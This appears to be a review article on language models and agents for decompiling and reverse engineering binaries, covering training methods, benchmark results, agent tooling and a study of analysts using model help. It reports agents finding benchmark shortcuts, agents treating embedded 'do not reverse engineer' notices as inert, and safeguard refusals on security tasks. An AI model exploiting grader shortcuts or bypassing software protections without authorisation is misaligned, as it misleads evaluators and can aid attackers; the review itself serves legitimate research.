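# Language models for decompilation and reverse engineering: capabilities, evidence and dual use

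## How language models read compiled programs

Reverse engineering software means working out what a program does, and how, without its source code. Most commercial software reaches its users as a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run but people can hardly read. For decades, specialists have analyzed binaries with tools that turn machine instructions into something closer to a programming language. Large language models now do parts of this work. Some write source code directly from machine instructions, some clean up the output of the older tools, and since 2025 a growing number operate those tools themselves. Easier reverse engineering helps both people who analyze malicious software and people who look for exploitable flaws in software whose source code they have never seen. How much each group gains depends partly on what the methods can recover.

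### What compilation discards

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C, into instructions for the processor. A preprocessor first deletes the comments and expands abbreviations. The compiler proper then produces assembly code, a written form of processor instructions. An assembler converts these into bytes, and a linker connects each function to the other functions it calls. The processor does not need the name of a variable or the reason for a loop, so most of that information is lost. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models for source recovery, lists variable names, custom data structures, class hierarchies and the customary shapes of loops and branches among the losses. Many developers also remove function names and other symbols before release, which leaves a stripped binary.

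Optimisation takes the result further from what the programmer wrote. To make a program faster, a compiler may copy one function's body into another, write out a loop's repetitions one after the other, or delete code that has no effect. Many different source files can compile to the same binary, so no tool can be certain of recovering the original. Kohli and colleagues describe the practical aim as readable code that behaves the same.

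A disassembler reverses only the last translation, turning the bytes back into assembly code called a disassembly. A decompiler goes further and produces C-like pseudocode. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, and Hex-Rays, the decompiler in the commercial program IDA Pro, convert the instructions into an intermediate form and trace how values move and where execution can jump. They then match patterns in the jumps to loops and conditions, and infer types where they can. These tools follow fixed rules and preserve the program's logic well, but their output is often hard to read.

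*LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The source code uses two nested `for` loops and refers to an item in the list as `num[i]`. In Ghidra's pseudocode, the same item appears as `*(float *)(param_2 + (long)local_24 * 4)`, where `param_2` is Ghidra's placeholder for the address where the list begins, `local_24` is the loop counter `i`, and 4 is the size of each number in bytes. The nested `for` loops become a `do-while` loop inside a `while` loop, and the call that takes an absolute value becomes a bitwise operation with a constant stored elsewhere in the binary. Ghidra also gives the function's return type as `undefined4`, meaning four bytes of unknown type, which a C compiler rejects. A practised reader can work this out in a few minutes, but a large program may contain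 a hundred thousand such functions.

### Who reads binaries

Hex-Rays, the maker of IDA Pro, presents case studies to customers that give a fair picture of how reverse engineering is used. They cover malware analysis and digital forensics, vulnerability research, intellectual property, automotive security and interoperability. Malware analysts have to work from binaries because malware writers do not publish their source code. Vulnerability researchers read binaries to find flaws before others do. Companies examine a competitor's product for signs of copied code, or work out an undocumented file format so that their own product can open it. Hobbyists also use reverse engineering to revive abandoned games.

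People who reverse engineer software for different purposes do much the same work. They find the part of the program that handles some input, work out what it does with that input, and check the answer. An attacker trying to get into a closed-source product does this too, and differs from a vulnerability researcher mainly in permission and in what they do with a flaw once they find it. Copying a product also overlaps with making other software compatible with it, because a description of a feature that is detailed enough to connect to it is often detailed enough to rebuild it.

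The labour required used to limit all of these activities. The newsletter article *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that a skilled person could always inspect machine code, but the cost usually made such projects impractical. In *11 posts tagged “reverse-engineering”*, the programmer Willison (2026) makes the same point about people who use coding agents to automate devices in their homes, work that was possible before but seldom worth the effort. Reducing the effort therefore brings in people who would not have tried, whether or not it helps those who already had the skill.

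### Training a model to translate machine code

Researchers began treating decompilation as a problem of translating assembly code well before chatbots. Work from 2018 used recurrent neural networks, an older design for processing sequences. Later open models had around 200 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Tan and colleagues released LLM4Decompile, a family of open models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, and tried two approaches that much of the field still follows. In end-to-end decompilation, the model writes C directly from the disassembly. In refinement, Ghidra first decompiles the binary into pseudocode, which the model then rewrites.

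Training data for either approach is easy to make, because anyone with source code and a compiler can produce matched pairs. Tan and colleagues took C functions from ExeBench, a public collection of five million, and compiled them for Linux at four optimisation levels, from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive), so each function yielded up to four disassemblies with the same correct answer. After removing duplicates and very short functions, they trained the end-to-end models in two stages. The first stage used 7.2 million samples that compile but cannot run, because the functions they call are missing. Such code is plentiful, and the models learned from it how assembly generally corresponds to C. The second stage used 1.6 million samples from complete, executable programs, which are scarcer but closer to the code an analyst would see.

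The training objective is the standard one for machine translation. For a text in which the tokens (word fragments) x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ hold the assembly code and xᵢ to xⱼ hold the original source, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

L = −Σ log P(xᵢ, …, xⱼ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

The loss L is small when the model assigns high probability to the programmer's original source code, given the assembly. Only the source tokens count towards it. Calculating the loss doesn't involve running the code, so the model learns to produce the most likely source text, which may not behave as the original program does. The characteristic danger of neural decompilers, according to Kohli and colleagues, is that they can produce clean, valid code that subtly changes what the program does. A conventional decompiler's faults are at least visible to someone reading its output.

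Tan and colleagues measured behaviour by re-executability, the share of decompiled functions that compile, run and pass a fixed set of tests. They compiled each C function, disassembled it, had the model write C from the disassembly, and ran the result against the original function's tests. One test set, HumanEval-Decompile, has 164 short programming exercises that depend only on standard C libraries. The other has 5,000 functions from real projects in ExeBench, many of which rely on data structures and functions defined elsewhere in the project.

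| System | HumanEval-Decompile, O0 | HumanEval-Decompile, O3 | HumanEval-Decompile, average | ExeBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, end-to-end | 30.5% | 11.6% | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| LLM4Decompile 6.7B, end-to-end | 68.1% | 37.2% | 45.4% | 18.0% |
| Ghidra alone | 34.8% | 14.0% | 20.1% | – |
| Ghidra, refined by GPT-4o | 47.0% | 31.1% | 35.2% | – |
| Ghidra, refined by LLM4Decompile 6.7B | 74.4% | 42.1% | 52.7% | – |

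The 6.7-billion-parameter model, working end to end, beat GPT-4o, then a leading general model, by 45.4% to 16.0% on the exercises and by 18.0% to 3.8% on the real functions. DeepSeek-Coder, the programming model the researchers started from, scored zero on both before the extra training, so specialised training mattered a great deal in 2024. The method was still far from practical use, since it failed on more than four in five functions from real projects. Optimisation also lowered its score, from 68% on unoptimised code to 39.5% at O1, the first optimisation level, and 37% at O3. Released software is normally optimised, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

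A side experiment suggests that these models learned narrowly. Tan and colleagues trained one version of the 6.7B model only on the non-running samples and another only on the executable ones. The first scored 37.5% on the exercises but only 6.8% on the real functions. The second scored 23.8% on the exercises and 26.7% on the real functions, where the main model, trained on both kinds of data, scored only 18.0%. Two-stage training improved the exercise score but seems to have lowered the score on the more realistic test.

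Refinement did better than end-to-end decompilation on the exercises, with much less training data, and a 22-billion-parameter version reached 64.2%. Ghidra has already recovered the logic, so the model's task is to rewrite poor C as good C, which suits it better. None of the systems came close to restoring the original text. The best results were around 14% on a measure of character-by-character similarity to the source, because the original names and layout are gone and the model has to generate new ones.

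Other groups refined pseudocode using general-purpose models without extra training. DeGPT, also from 2024, gave GPT-3.5 three roles. A referee decided whether a function needed simpler structure, comments or better names, an advisor proposed the edits, and an operator rejected any edit that failed a check on the code's meaning. DecGPT returned compiler and runtime error messages to the model so it could correct its output. Such feedback has since become more common. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) criticises generating a whole function in one pass, and uses feedback to locate and repair errors over several turns. Of the 18 methods in Kohli and colleagues' survey, 12 still generate code in a single pass, five use a repair loop, and one is an agent that chooses its own tools.

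### Obfuscation and the first argument about misuse

Developers can obfuscate their binaries, making them harder to analyse without changing how they behave. Tan and colleagues tested two basic techniques. Control flow flattening breaks a function into pieces and routes them through one central switch, which hides the order in which they run. Bogus control flow adds branches that the program never takes. Flattening cut the re-executability of their refinement model's output from 52.7% to 5.2%, and bogus branches cut it to 11.6%. On flattened code, the model did worse than the unrefined Ghidra output, which scored 7.9%.

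Tan and colleagues argued from this result that their release posed little risk to intellectual property, because companies typically apply several complex obfuscation methods before shipping software and two simple ones were enough to defeat the model. The measurement is sound within its limits, but the argument is weaker than it looks. All of the training pairs came from ordinary compiler output, so the failure may reflect a lack of obfuscated training examples more than any lasting barrier. Much software ships without obfuscation, and the argument addresses copying but not the search for vulnerabilities. Malware authors also obfuscate their programs, so this limit would hinder defenders too. The benchmarks below include later tests of newer models on protected programs.

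### From plugins to agents

Decompiling one function well leaves most of an analyst's work undone, because the analyst must still decide which of many thousands of functions matter and how they fit together. The first widely used aids were plugins for IDA and Ghidra. The analyst chooses which function to examine, the plugin sends its pseudocode to a language model, and the model returns a summary and suggested names for the function and its variables. *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, presents models connected to these tools as a complement to malware analysts, not a replacement. A controlled study, discussed later, measured how novices and experts perform with assistance inside a decompiler.

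Agents take over the choice of which parts of a program to examine. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Most connections between agents and reverse-engineering software use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a model call outside programs. An early and popular one is *ida-pro-mcp*, whose code repository dates from 25 March 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Its developer, mrexodia, says the plugin lets a model decompile and disassemble functions, look up cross-references (the places where one part of a program refers to another), rename things and use the debugger.

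Hex-Rays, the vendor of IDA, has since released an official MCP server. Its *Agentic IDA with idalib* documents how the server can attach to a session an analyst already has open or run IDA without a window. The agent can instead write and run its own analysis scripts. In *IDA Pro MCP*, mrexodia now recommends the official server over the community one, and Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.5 Is Here* advertises a paid agent as an add-on.

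Cellebrite Labs, part of a digital forensics company, publishes ghidra-rpc, which keeps Ghidra running in the background so that an agent can send typed commands and get structured text back. According to Popular AI, the commands let the agent trace a function's callers, define data structures, compare two versions of a binary and change the code.

Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) gives coding agents access to many such tools through a single connection. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) reported in October that the open-source project linked agents such as Claude Code and Codex to Ghidra, IDA and a similar tool, Hopper. It also reported that the project had over 200,000 stars, the bookmarks that users leave on the code-hosting site GitHub, but these measure interest and are little evidence of results. *REA*, by the developer morluto, gives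 a more informative example from DX-Ball, an old game. Starting from incomplete pseudocode, the project reconstructed in C one very small function, which places a sound to the left or right. The new version matched the original on 3,205 test cases and compiled to exactly the same 63 bytes.

The project's description also shows that legitimate and illegitimate uses can be hard to separate. It suggests that readers who like a feature in someone else's app have an agent investigate it and build a version for their own product. Its disclaimer limits use to lawful purposes, such as research, interoperability and analysis of software that the user owns or has authority to examine.

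### One turn of the loop

Suppose someone asks an agent how an old game protects its saved files against editing. The agent searches the binary for text such as "save file corrupt" and looks up the function that uses it, which has a placeholder name like `FUN_14001A230`. The agent decompiles that function and sees that it compares a number read from the file with one returned by a second function. It decompiles the second function, which adds up the bytes in a block, and finds that one of that function's callers writes saved files. The agent hypothesizes that the second function computes a checksum, a number used to detect changes to a file. It renames the function `compute_save_checksum` and adds a comment with its reasons.

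The agent then tests its interpretation by writing a short script that performs the same calculation on a real saved file and comparing the result with the number stored there. The numbers differ, so the agent goes back to the caller and notices that the block begins 16 bytes into the file, after a header. It corrects the script, the numbers match, and it updates the comment. Popular AI describes the same cycle of inspecting, inferring, testing and revising, and regards it as the important change from earlier models that could only explain isolated snippets. The test matters because it checks the agent's interpretation against the program's real behaviour, a check that LLM4Decompile's training objective lacked.

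Renaming matters because a large program's pseudocode far exceeds a model's context, the amount of text it can attend to at once. IDA and Ghidra keep a database for each program that stores every name, type and comment. Once the agent has renamed a function, the new name appears wherever the decompiler shows a call to that function. This makes the next function the agent opens a little easier to read, even if the earlier work is no longer in its context. Popular AI calls the database the agent's external memory. People can inspect it too. When clearbluejar had a model annotate the firmware of a network storage device in *pyghidra-mcp Meets Ghidra GUI*, each edit appeared in Ghidra's window as it happened and went into the undo history.

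Stored conclusions can also remain after the evidence for them is gone. If the agent gives a function the wrong name, the mistake carries into every later reading, and a confident guess looks the same as a tested name. In *LLM assisted reverse engineering*, ioma8 (2026), who has two decades of experience, describes ways to deal with this. ioma8 has agents write all findings to files, partly so that they don't lose track when the software condenses a long session to save space. An agent that gets stuck must write down one hypothesis, design an experiment to settle it, and record the result before going on. ioma8 also reads the agent's reasoning and intervenes when it pursues a dead end, for instance by telling it to follow the program's text strings instead of its cross-references.

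Cisco Talos' *Scripting the disassembler* describes an agent that built a reference database for the 1,165-entry instruction set used by old Visual Basic programs. The agent collected examples from a real program, then checked each instruction's meaning against the code that carries it out. Later agents can use the database to decompile other programs of the same kind.

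## What benchmarks show, from single functions to protected programs

A decompiled function can pass every test used to compute a re-executability score and still behave incorrectly on inputs the tests don't cover. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured how often this happens. Their method, Decompile-Diverge, tests for behavioural agreement, meaning that the decompiled code acts like the original on a wide range of inputs.

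### Passing the tests with the wrong code

For each function, Decompile-Diverge builds a small driver program that feeds inputs to the original code. A fuzzer generates these inputs by altering earlier ones and keeping those that reach new parts of the function. Liu and colleagues fix the set of inputs before they look at any decompiled code. They then swap in the decompiled version, run it on the same inputs, and compare the return value, the data the function writes and the program's global variables. Any difference on even one input, including a new crash or a hang, counts as divergence. On functions from GitHub, the inputs reached 90% of the lines on average, so the tests probably missed some differences and the agreement rates are upper limits.

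Decompiled code can pass its tests and still be wrong. The function `decode6`, from the ExeBench collection, converts an index into a column x and a row y on a grid divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. SK2Decompile, a model that refines Hex-Rays pseudocode, wrote an incorrect version that passes all ten tests supplied with the function because none of them reaches the last band.

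Take index 100 on a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high. A full band holds 6 × 8 = 48 positions, so the two full bands hold 96, and index 100 falls in the last band, which is 4 columns wide. The original code subtracts 96 from 100, which leaves 4, and computes

x = 2 × 6 + (4 mod 4) = 12

y = 7 − (4 ÷ 4) = 6

SK2Decompile's version uses one variable for both the standard band width and the width of the current band. When that variable changes from 6 to 4, the code subtracts 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 instead of 96. This leaves 36, and the result is

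x = 2 × 4 + (36 mod 4) = 8

y = 7 − (36 ÷ 4) = −2

Row −2 is outside the grid. The code compiles and reads well, but it matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs. LLM4Decompile's version also passed the ten tests but matched on only 66 inputs, because it replaced a division with a multiplication that overflows on very large numbers. The output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays was clumsier but matched on all 100.

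Errors like this are fairly uncommon in the established test collections. Of the decompiled functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9% diverged on the generated inputs, mostly by returning a wrong result without crashing. The older scores are therefore somewhat inflated but still useful. Real library code is harder to decompile. Liu and colleagues tested 291 functions from GitHub projects and 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The table gives results as percentages of each full set.

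| System | GitHub: compiles | GitHub: agrees | Vulnerable: compiles | Vulnerable: agrees | Vulnerable: flaw lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra alone | 75% | 74% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Ghidra, refined by LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% | 64% | 38% | 9% |
| Ghidra, refined by DeGPT (with a Qwen model) | 74% | 69% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays alone | 81% | 78% | 23% | 19% | 1% |
| Hex-Rays, refined by GLM-5.2 | 80% | 71% | 31% | 25% | 3% |
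| GLM-5.2, end-to-end | 41% | 28% | 23% | 8% | 4% |

On the GitHub functions, LLM4Decompile raised the share of Ghidra's output that compiles from 75% to 90%, but behavioural agreement fell from 74% to 62%. Ranking the two by compile rate alone would therefore favour the worse one. LLM4Decompile fixed 42 functions for which Ghidra's output was wrong or did not compile, and broke 77 that Ghidra had right.

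Most of the systems tested were specialised decompilation models that rewrite a function without running the binary to check the result. The tests included no leading closed model. Agreement fell by 7 points when GLM-5.2, a recent general-purpose model with openly available weights, refined Hex-Rays output, and by 12 points when LLM4Decompile refined Ghidra output. The loss may therefore shrink with better models.

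### Invented details and visible gaps

A conventional decompiler leaves a raw offset such as `a1+40` for a value 40 bytes into a structure of unknown layout. A model that writes ordinary C has to supply a field name and a type instead. Nearly all the rewriting systems that Liu and colleagues examined removed between 40% and 98% of such visible signs of missing information. DeGPT, which edits the pseudocode in place, removed 16% and stayed close to Ghidra's behaviour.

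A model may replace a raw expression such as `a1+40` with a guessed name such as `packet->length`. An analyst who would have checked the raw expression then has little reason to look again. A wrong guess can change what the program does, for instance by giving a number the wrong width. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those in which the model had introduced a field, type or function call diverged from the original, compared with 20% of the rest.

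Liu and colleagues checked 60 flagged outputs by hand and found that 12% of the new names referred to things with no counterpart in the original. In the other cases, the model had renamed or replaced something real, often by calling a standard library function where the project had its own. Difficult functions may lead to both new names and errors, so the association between the two doesn't prove that one causes the other, although it held among functions of similar length.

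For security work, the worst decompilation error is one that removes a vulnerability, because someone searching the decompiled code would then conclude that the function is safe. In LLM4Decompile's output, 25 of the 287 vulnerable functions no longer crashed on an input that crashes the original. Those 25 are about one in seven of the functions that compiled. A vulnerability may depend on a missing check or a number type that is too narrow, and a model that writes the more usual version of the code removes the flaw by accident.

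Refinement still raised agreement on this set from 27% to 38%, because so little of Ghidra's original output compiled. Analysts can reasonably use the refined code to orient themselves, then check anything important against the conventional decompiler's output or the running program.

### Whole programs

Agents can do that kind of checking themselves. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, which tests them on whole programs. Specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, which average about 16,900 lines of code. Compiling these in different ways, with and without protection, produced 262 binaries, each with six graded tasks.

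The programs fall into five domains:

- For a network protocol, the agent gets a client program and five partial recordings of traffic. It must write its own client that takes a live server through every stage of the protocol.
- For a file format, it gets a compressor with no decompressor and must decode six archives exactly.
- For a game, it must trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play.
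- For malware, it must write a tool that cleans up after a harmless imitation of a malicious program.
- For firmware, it must gain increasing control of an emulated device.

The agent has standard tools, including Ghidra and a debugger, and gets no feedback on its score while it works. Spence and colleagues also had agents look for shortcuts during development. In one early version, an agent found a hidden behaviour by searching for its name, which the developers had left in the binary as readable text.

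The public tests used the models as customers get them, with cyber safeguards on (the refusals, classifiers and access rules that limit what a model will do on security tasks). Every model ran in the same simple agent software, with limits of 500 steps and six hours. The table shows six of the eight models, and the scores cover only runs that produced a gradable result.

| Model | Graded, of 262 | Fully solved | Mean score, of 6 | Cost per binary |
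|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 (82.3%) | 5.55 | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 (31.5%) | 3.69 | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 (26.9%) | 2.58 | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 (12.5%) | 1.91 | $23.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 2 (0.8%) | 0.85 | $0.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0.21 | $26.60 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far ahead and cheaper than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But 81 of its runs produced nothing to grade, which Spence and colleagues attribute mainly to refusals on cyber-safety grounds. Counting those runs as failures would lower its success rate from 82% to 57%. The missing runs include every game and every piece of firmware, 70 binaries in all, so Astra's public score covers only protocols, file formats and malware. Games were its weakest domain when it ran without safeguards.

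Open-weight models matter for questions of misuse because anyone can run them free of the developer's access rules. On this evidence, GLM-5.2 was no threat to a realistic program. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), dated 1 September, also shows GLM-5.2 solving none of the binaries. The leaderboard lists only five models, with more still under evaluation, so it is a poor guide to what newer open-weight models can do.

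### Why the same model has two scores

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran models internally in their own agent software, without cyber safeguards or budget limits. Astra reached 88.0% pass@1, the share of binaries fully solved in one attempt, and 99.2% pass@4, the share solved in at least one of four attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1%. Sol reached 55.8% and 68.7%, although it had solved only 31.5% of its graded binaries in the public test.

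By elimination, the agent software is a likely cause of much of the gap. The public test used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple loop, while OpenAI used Codex, its own product for long coding sessions. Extra attempts do not explain the gap, because pass@1 is an average over single attempts. Refusals explain little of it, since Sol produced a gradable result on 254 of 262 binaries in the public test. The limits on steps and time probably weren't decisive, as Sol's average run took 196 steps and 88 minutes. Spence and colleagues did not vary the software alone, so the contribution of each change remains uncertain.

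The gain also varied by type of program. Vals AI reports that Sol fully solved 44% of the file-format binaries in the public setting, while the internal results average 94% across programming languages. On games, Sol went from solving none to about 13%. Its performance also depended on the amount of reasoning, with pass@1 in the internal runs rising from 5.8% at medium effort to 55.8% at maximum effort.

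Readers need to know the test setting before they compare scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, lists SRE-Bench scores of 88.0% for Astra, 55.9% for Sol and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 score matches the public test result, which was subject to safeguards and limits, while the other two come from internal runs. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write SRE-Bench. The binaries are kept private so that they don't end up in training data, which means outsiders can request an evaluation but cannot inspect the tasks.

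### Protection as a cost

Compiler optimisation, which sharply lowered LLM4Decompile's scores in 2024, made almost no difference to the four strongest models on SRE-Bench. Removing symbols made no difference to Astra, but it lowered the scores of Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by 10% to 15% and those of the four weakest models by at least half. Weaker models seem to rely heavily on names to navigate a program.

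Protection was a much larger obstacle for most models. Spence and colleagues wrote a protection suite with 44 mechanisms, many of which have no public implementation. The suite encrypts a program in small pieces and, in some configurations, decrypts each piece only when the program needs it. Ordinary anti-debugging code quits if it detects a debugger, and an analyst can remove that check. In this suite, the result of the check becomes part of the decryption key, so running the program under a debugger produces the wrong key and unusable code.

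In the public test, with the build otherwise the same, protection cut Sol's mean score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of six and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's fell by 0.10. Astra's cost per point rose from $2.15 on unprotected binaries to $3.18 on protected ones, while Sol's rose from $6.52 to $22.39.

These results weaken Tan and colleagues' 2024 argument that obfuscation would prevent misuse of such models. The model they tested read a single function and could not run anything. An agent can run the program, and Spence and colleagues acknowledge that no protection on the analyst's own machine can permanently hide code that the processor must eventually execute. Protection now makes the task moderately harder for the best agents, and, at least in the public setting, it still stops weaker ones.

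Fable 5.1's collapse in the public test is weak evidence of what its underlying model can do. Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model, and according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's published assessment, Fable has additional classifiers. In the internal runs, Mythos fully solved 54% of the unprotected binaries and between 50% and 53% under each form of protection. It solved nearly all of the protocols and file formats, protected or not, but few of the games or malware samples. The classifiers, the simpler agent software or the limits on each run may have caused Fable's collapse.

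Spence and colleagues also placed notices in the protected programs asking automated readers not to reverse engineer them. Capable agents recognised the notices as inert in a single step, and in one configuration the notice helped an agent find the protected code.

### What the malware scores measure

Malware was the worst domain for most models in the public test. Sol averaged 2.06 out of six, Fable 5.1 scored 0.19 and GLM-5.2 scored zero, while Astra reached 5.72. The task requires more than understanding malware, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't understand it. The agent's cleanup tool must remove each malicious change, stop it from returning and leave every harmless file intact. A tool that alters even one file that was there before the infection scores zero.

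That standard is reasonable for a tool that will run on a damaged computer, but an analyst who only wants to know what a sample does could still get useful help from a model that scores zero. Scores also depend on the instructions. When Anthropic added one sentence explaining how the cleanup task is graded, Opus 5.5's pass@1 across the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%.

### Small programs and memorised code

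Most earlier tests of agents used much smaller programs. CrackMeBench, for example, has 12 purpose-built programs that average 36 lines of code, according to Spence and colleagues. Other benchmarks take their programs from public projects or old competitions, so a model may have seen the code in training. Recognising a program reveals much of what a reverse engineer is supposed to work out.

Spence and colleagues tested how much size and familiarity matter by giving Sol and the older GPT-5.5 the same task on three compression programs, each compiled in eight ways without protection. The first was new but had only about 1,100 lines. The second was an existing public program with about 200 lines changed. Both models solved every version of these two, for less than $3 each. The third was the full-size private compressor from SRE-Bench. Sol solved seven of its eight versions, at about $31 each,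 and GPT-5.5 solved three.

High scores on small or public programs are therefore weak evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar software of realistic size. The experiment is weaker evidence about memorisation, because the private compressor combines six modified compression methods with its own error correction and may be harder for reasons other than being new. A cleaner test would compare programs of equal difficulty that differ only in whether the model has seen them.

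Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents 50 tasks modelled on ProgramBench, in which an agent can run a program but not read its code, and must write a replacement that behaves the same. Vetto argues that a model trained on a project's source can't necessarily reproduce it from the program's behaviour. This is plausible for a long rebuilding task, but in reverse engineering a model can benefit from much less than full recall. For example, a model that recognises a binary as a variant of a familiar compressor can use that to decide what to look for.

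SRE-Bench has limits of its own. Nineteen programs is a small sample, and commercial software can run to millions of lines.

### Choosing an answer without a grader

Astra's 99.2% pass@4 means that at least one of its four attempts passed the private grader for all but two of the 262 binaries. Astra solved 191 binaries on all four attempts, but on 69 it produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and an analyst, who has no such grader, would have to tell them apart. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could do this, so the 88.0% pass@1 is the better guide for practical work.

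The choice is harder for some targets than others. With a file format, the agent can compress a file of its own, decode the result and check whether it matches the original. Astra solved over 99% of those binaries on a single attempt. It averaged about 68% on the games' hidden behaviours, which produce no visible sign when they occur.

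## A controlled study of novice and expert analysts

An analyst who works with a model has to decide which of its answers to believe, and benchmarks that score models working alone do not measure this. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had novices and experts analyse one program with a language model's help and another without it, and compared how quickly each group came to understand the code.

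### How the experiment worked

Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About two thirds called the models occasionally beneficial, a quarter called them highly advantageous, and 7% found them unhelpful. Respondents most often used the models to summarise functions, but also to suggest names, recognise known algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and explain library functions. The researchers built all of these uses into a plugin for IDA Pro and added a chat window. Participants could choose among several models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o as the default.

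Of the survey's respondents, 48 completed the experiment in 2024 and 2025. Half described themselves as experts and had six years of experience on average. The other half described themselves as novices but averaged two years of experience, so they were not beginners. The researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts and looked for people who had already used models for this work.

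Each participant analysed two small stripped binaries with 26 functions each. One, RPC, imitates a server with its own encrypted protocol and has 427 lines of source code. The other, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager with 461 lines. Participants had to work out how someone could read a protected file and explain the method in writing. The model features were available for only one of the two programs, chosen at random. Participants could read the code in IDA Pro but could not run it or use a debugger.

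Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8. Seven points were for specific facts about the program, and a fully correct solution earned an eight. The main measure is the understanding rate:

understanding rate = score ÷ minutes spent

A participant who scores 4 in 50 minutes therefore has a rate of 0.08 points a minute.

### Novices gained and experts hardly did

Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without the model and 0.07 with it. Basque and colleagues report an increase of about 98%, evidently calculated from unrounded figures, with p = 0.03. They class the effect size of 0.38 as medium, which fits their scale for Cliff's delta, a measure of how often values in one group exceed those in the other. If the figure is Cliff's delta, a randomly chosen novice session with the model would have a higher rate of points per minute than one without it about 69% of the time.

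The paper also gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06 in one place. That figure probably averages sessions with and without the model, because the other scores presented as unaided beside it match the averages for all sessions.

Experts averaged about 0.08 points a minute and improved only marginally with the model, a change that was not statistically significant. Novices with the model scored at a rate that did not differ significantly from that of experts with or without it. In a talk on the study, Basque and colleagues reported 728 queries from experts and 789 from novices, so the experts' smaller gain was not due to ignoring the model.

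Assistance brought the average novice close to the experts, but individual results varied widely. The ten fastest participants with the model were five novices and five experts, with an average rate of 0.17. The ten slowest averaged 0.02, and nine of them were novices, more than a third of the novice group.

### Where the help came from

The model was most useful for recognising standard algorithms. One function in the study consists of shifts and other bitwise operations on variables with names like `v4`. The model's summary identified it in one sentence as decryption with the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA). An expert may recognise TEA from a constant in the code, while a novice may never have heard of it, which would help explain why novices gained more.

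With the model, experts also got through four functions that implement standard algorithms more than twice as fast. But on two functions with custom logic, they took several times longer than experts without the model. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a summary from one of the institutions involved, suggests that experts often spent the time they had saved on the unfamiliar parts. It also points to the effort of checking a model's output, and compares the result with a trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools.

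The same pattern appears in function names. For the 13 functions that implement known algorithms, the model's names were right 85% of the time and people's 66%. The paper calls this difference significant but prints p = 0.4, presumably a misprint. For the other 37 functions, the model's names were right 57% of the time and people's 65%, a difference that is not significant.

With the model, the average number of names, types and comments in participants' databases rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. The model's additions did not correlate significantly with understanding (p = 0.34), but those that people made by hand did (p = 0.01). Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function helps because it makes the analyst commit to a view of what the function does. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who already understands a program can name more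 of it.

Reading a model's summary and then manually renaming the function was associated with a higher understanding rate. Participants did this 154 times, far more often than any other combination of a model's answer and a manual edit. Names that help an agent by serving as its memory may be less helpful to a person who accepts them without working out why they fit.

### False leads and over-reliance

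Three participants wrongly reported that RPC had a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes data past the memory set aside for it. The model had suggested the flaw when they asked it for vulnerabilities, in a different function each time, and they spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions. According to the talk, all three then submitted an incorrect solution early. Participants who used the vulnerability feature more also tended to score lower (effect size −0.35), although those who were already struggling may have turned to it more.

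The talk reports three detected hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. This is a minimum, because the researchers found the three in the final write-ups, which would not include false leads that analysts caught in time. One expert recalled the model reporting another kind of memory flaw that was not there. EURECOM's summary overstates the problem by attributing false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions to the model. The paper reports misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 write-ups, but ten of those came from people working without the model.

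Over-reliance is harder to measure. The ten worst performers queried the model about 3.4 times per function, twice as often as the ten best, and also used it about twice as much on long functions. Nine of the ten best asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it. Basque and colleagues conclude that models help most when an analyst first sees a function and less with each further query. But participants may have kept asking because they were stuck, so the study can't show that repeated questions made anyone perform worse. One expert admitted to relying on the model too much in order to go faster, and said "it caused me to miss important details".

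### What a higher rate does and doesn't establish

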